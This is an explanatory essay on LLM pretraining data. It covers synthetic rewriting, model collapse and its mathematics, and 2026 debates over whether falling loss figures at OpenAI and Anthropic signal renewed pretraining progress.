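Rewriting a text therefore gets more out of it than repeating it does, and works best when the rewritten pages are mixed with original ones. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixes. With large amounts of text, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and models trained only on invented textbooks did noticeably worse on many kinds of text.

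A model that rewrites a page can add only what it has already learned, along with any mistakes it makes. Checking the model's output can add something new, as it did when the Olmo 3 developers kept only the generated programs that passed automatic tests. Synthetic text is therefore a more promising source of new ability in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it, than in history, where generating more text provides no new evidence of what happened.

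### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also make later models worse. Suppose 10 of 100 documents mention a rare disease. A model that imitates them perfectly has a 10% chance of mentioning the disease in each document it writes. If it writes 100 new documents, the number that mention the disease might by chance be 7 or 13 instead of 10.

Now suppose it is 7, and the next model trains only on the new documents. That model learns a rate of 7%, and nothing in its training text corrects the rate to 10%. Its own documents might contain 5 mentions, or 9. If a generation produces none, the disease is gone permanently, because it won't appear in any later model's training text. If this continues long enough, the variety in the original collection is lost, with a 90% chance that no document mentions the disease and a 10% chance that every document does.

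Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in real networks in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. News coverage often presented the result as a threat to all future models, because more and more of the web is machine-written.

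But the collapse depends on throwing the earlier text away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all of that text and added each model's output to it. Language models trained this way on short children's stories did not get steadily worse, while models trained only on the previous model's output did.

The example with the disease shows why. When each generation replaces the last, every new set of documents adds a fresh random error of about the same size. When the text accumulates, the first 100 synthetic documents make up half of the collection, the next 100 a third, and the next 100 a quarter, so each new error matters less. If $p$ is the original rate, $n$ is the number of documents per generation and $g$ is the number of generations, the variance of the rate is approximately

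$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,g$$

for the first few generations with replacement, and at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\cdots\right) \approx 0.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

with accumulation, no matter how many generations follow. In the example, the typical error after 25 generations is about 14 percentage points with replacement. With accumulation it never exceeds about 2.4 points. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple statistical model, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of generations in one case and stays below a fixed limit in the other.

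Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues support this, since keeping just 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage. Developers are in a similar position because they still have web pages collected before ChatGPT existed and can choose how much machine-written text to add.

Accumulation is less effective when the synthetic text is biased as well as random. A model sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would mention the disease in about 1% of its documents rather than 10%. After nine batches of such text, the rate in the whole collection would fall to a little over 1%, even with the originals included. Developers therefore also need to control the share of synthetic text and check what it leaves out.

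### Has pretraining stalled?

In December 2024, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. OpenAI's results were consistent with this prediction for about another year, as loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

The loss then fell quickly in 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's article, measured on held-out code. Perplexity and the typical probability follow from the log-perplexity:

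| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, so it is lower than the ordinary average. The last model could compress the same code into about 16% less space than GPT-4 could, if both split it into the same tokens. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

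Cotra and Denain, who work with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The series has only 13 models, so the result depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as roughly four to ten times.

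The lack of improvement in loss before 2026 is weak evidence of a text shortage. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore get better predictions from a bigger network well before the general improvement began. Loss may have stayed level in its other models from that period partly because the company preferred networks that were cheaper to run.

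Anthropic's results also make a general shortage less likely. Its loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, according to the curve that Kaplan published in December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had no flat period before it. The two companies used different test text, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

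### How reliable are the loss figures?

OpenAI's series could exaggerate the change in 2026 if the company didn't correct for GPT-4o's new token vocabulary. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 nats on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new vocabulary divides the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model will score about 0.95. Without a correction, this increase could hide real progress around 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden, but it couldn't cause the fall in 2026 unless the vocabulary changed again.

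Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies trends in AI, has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually hard sample would have been hard for all of them. But a small set of code from one company might still distort the curve if it contained a few styles or programming tools that newer models had trained on more.

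A related objection is that OpenAI tested only code. If its recent models trained on a larger share of code, they could have improved at predicting code but not other text. Ivanov checked this with public models by measuring their loss on web text, code and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, and choosing one over another hardly changed the results. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's training mix may have changed in ways that the public models' mixes did not.

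We can be fairly confident that pretraining improved in 2026, because the fall at OpenAI was large and Anthropic's separate measurements also fell. The exact size of the acceleration is much less certain.

### Loss and ability can change at different times

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found that three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. On those three, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times faster than other models. The speedup began in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. The fourth measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had less data from before reasoning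 models.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that point. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of December 5, in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output. One model might turn 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning into a correct answer, while another with the same loss gets stuck or repeats itself. Both indexes let models write at length, so a model that uses long outputs better can score higher with the same loss.

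This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits what the companies report. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ability on Epoch AI's index but hardly changed the loss. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason first does not lower its perplexity. The loss measures one prediction at a time on text that someone else wrote, so it barely reflects a model's ability to plan, check its work or recover from an error.

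The same gap matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor them. If public models are a good guide, Ivanov's results imply that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but they think current base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a shortage of human text would no longer be enough to keep AI below human ability.

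A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable, since almost anything can be said without a Z. An auditor would notice this gap but might miss a subtler one.

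A given drop in loss is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. If a perfect predictor would score 0.60 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss. If a perfect predictor would score 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 15%. The loss scale also doesn't show at what point particular abilities will appear. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which loss.

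### What the companies haven't published

The published loss figures don't show how much of the improvement came from more text, more computation or better methods. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said how many tokens their recent models trained on, how often they repeated them, or how many were written by a model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training computation instead of date. Extra computation could explain the gain if the newest models fell on the same curve as the old ones, while a lower loss for the same computation would probably be due to better data or methods. Raschka expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

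One outside guess, from the forum writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. gw argues that the company then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The loss began to fall faster at about that time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone finds a better one.

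If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare capacity. But according to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. Such advances could let models learn more from the same text, which would make the size of the web matter less.
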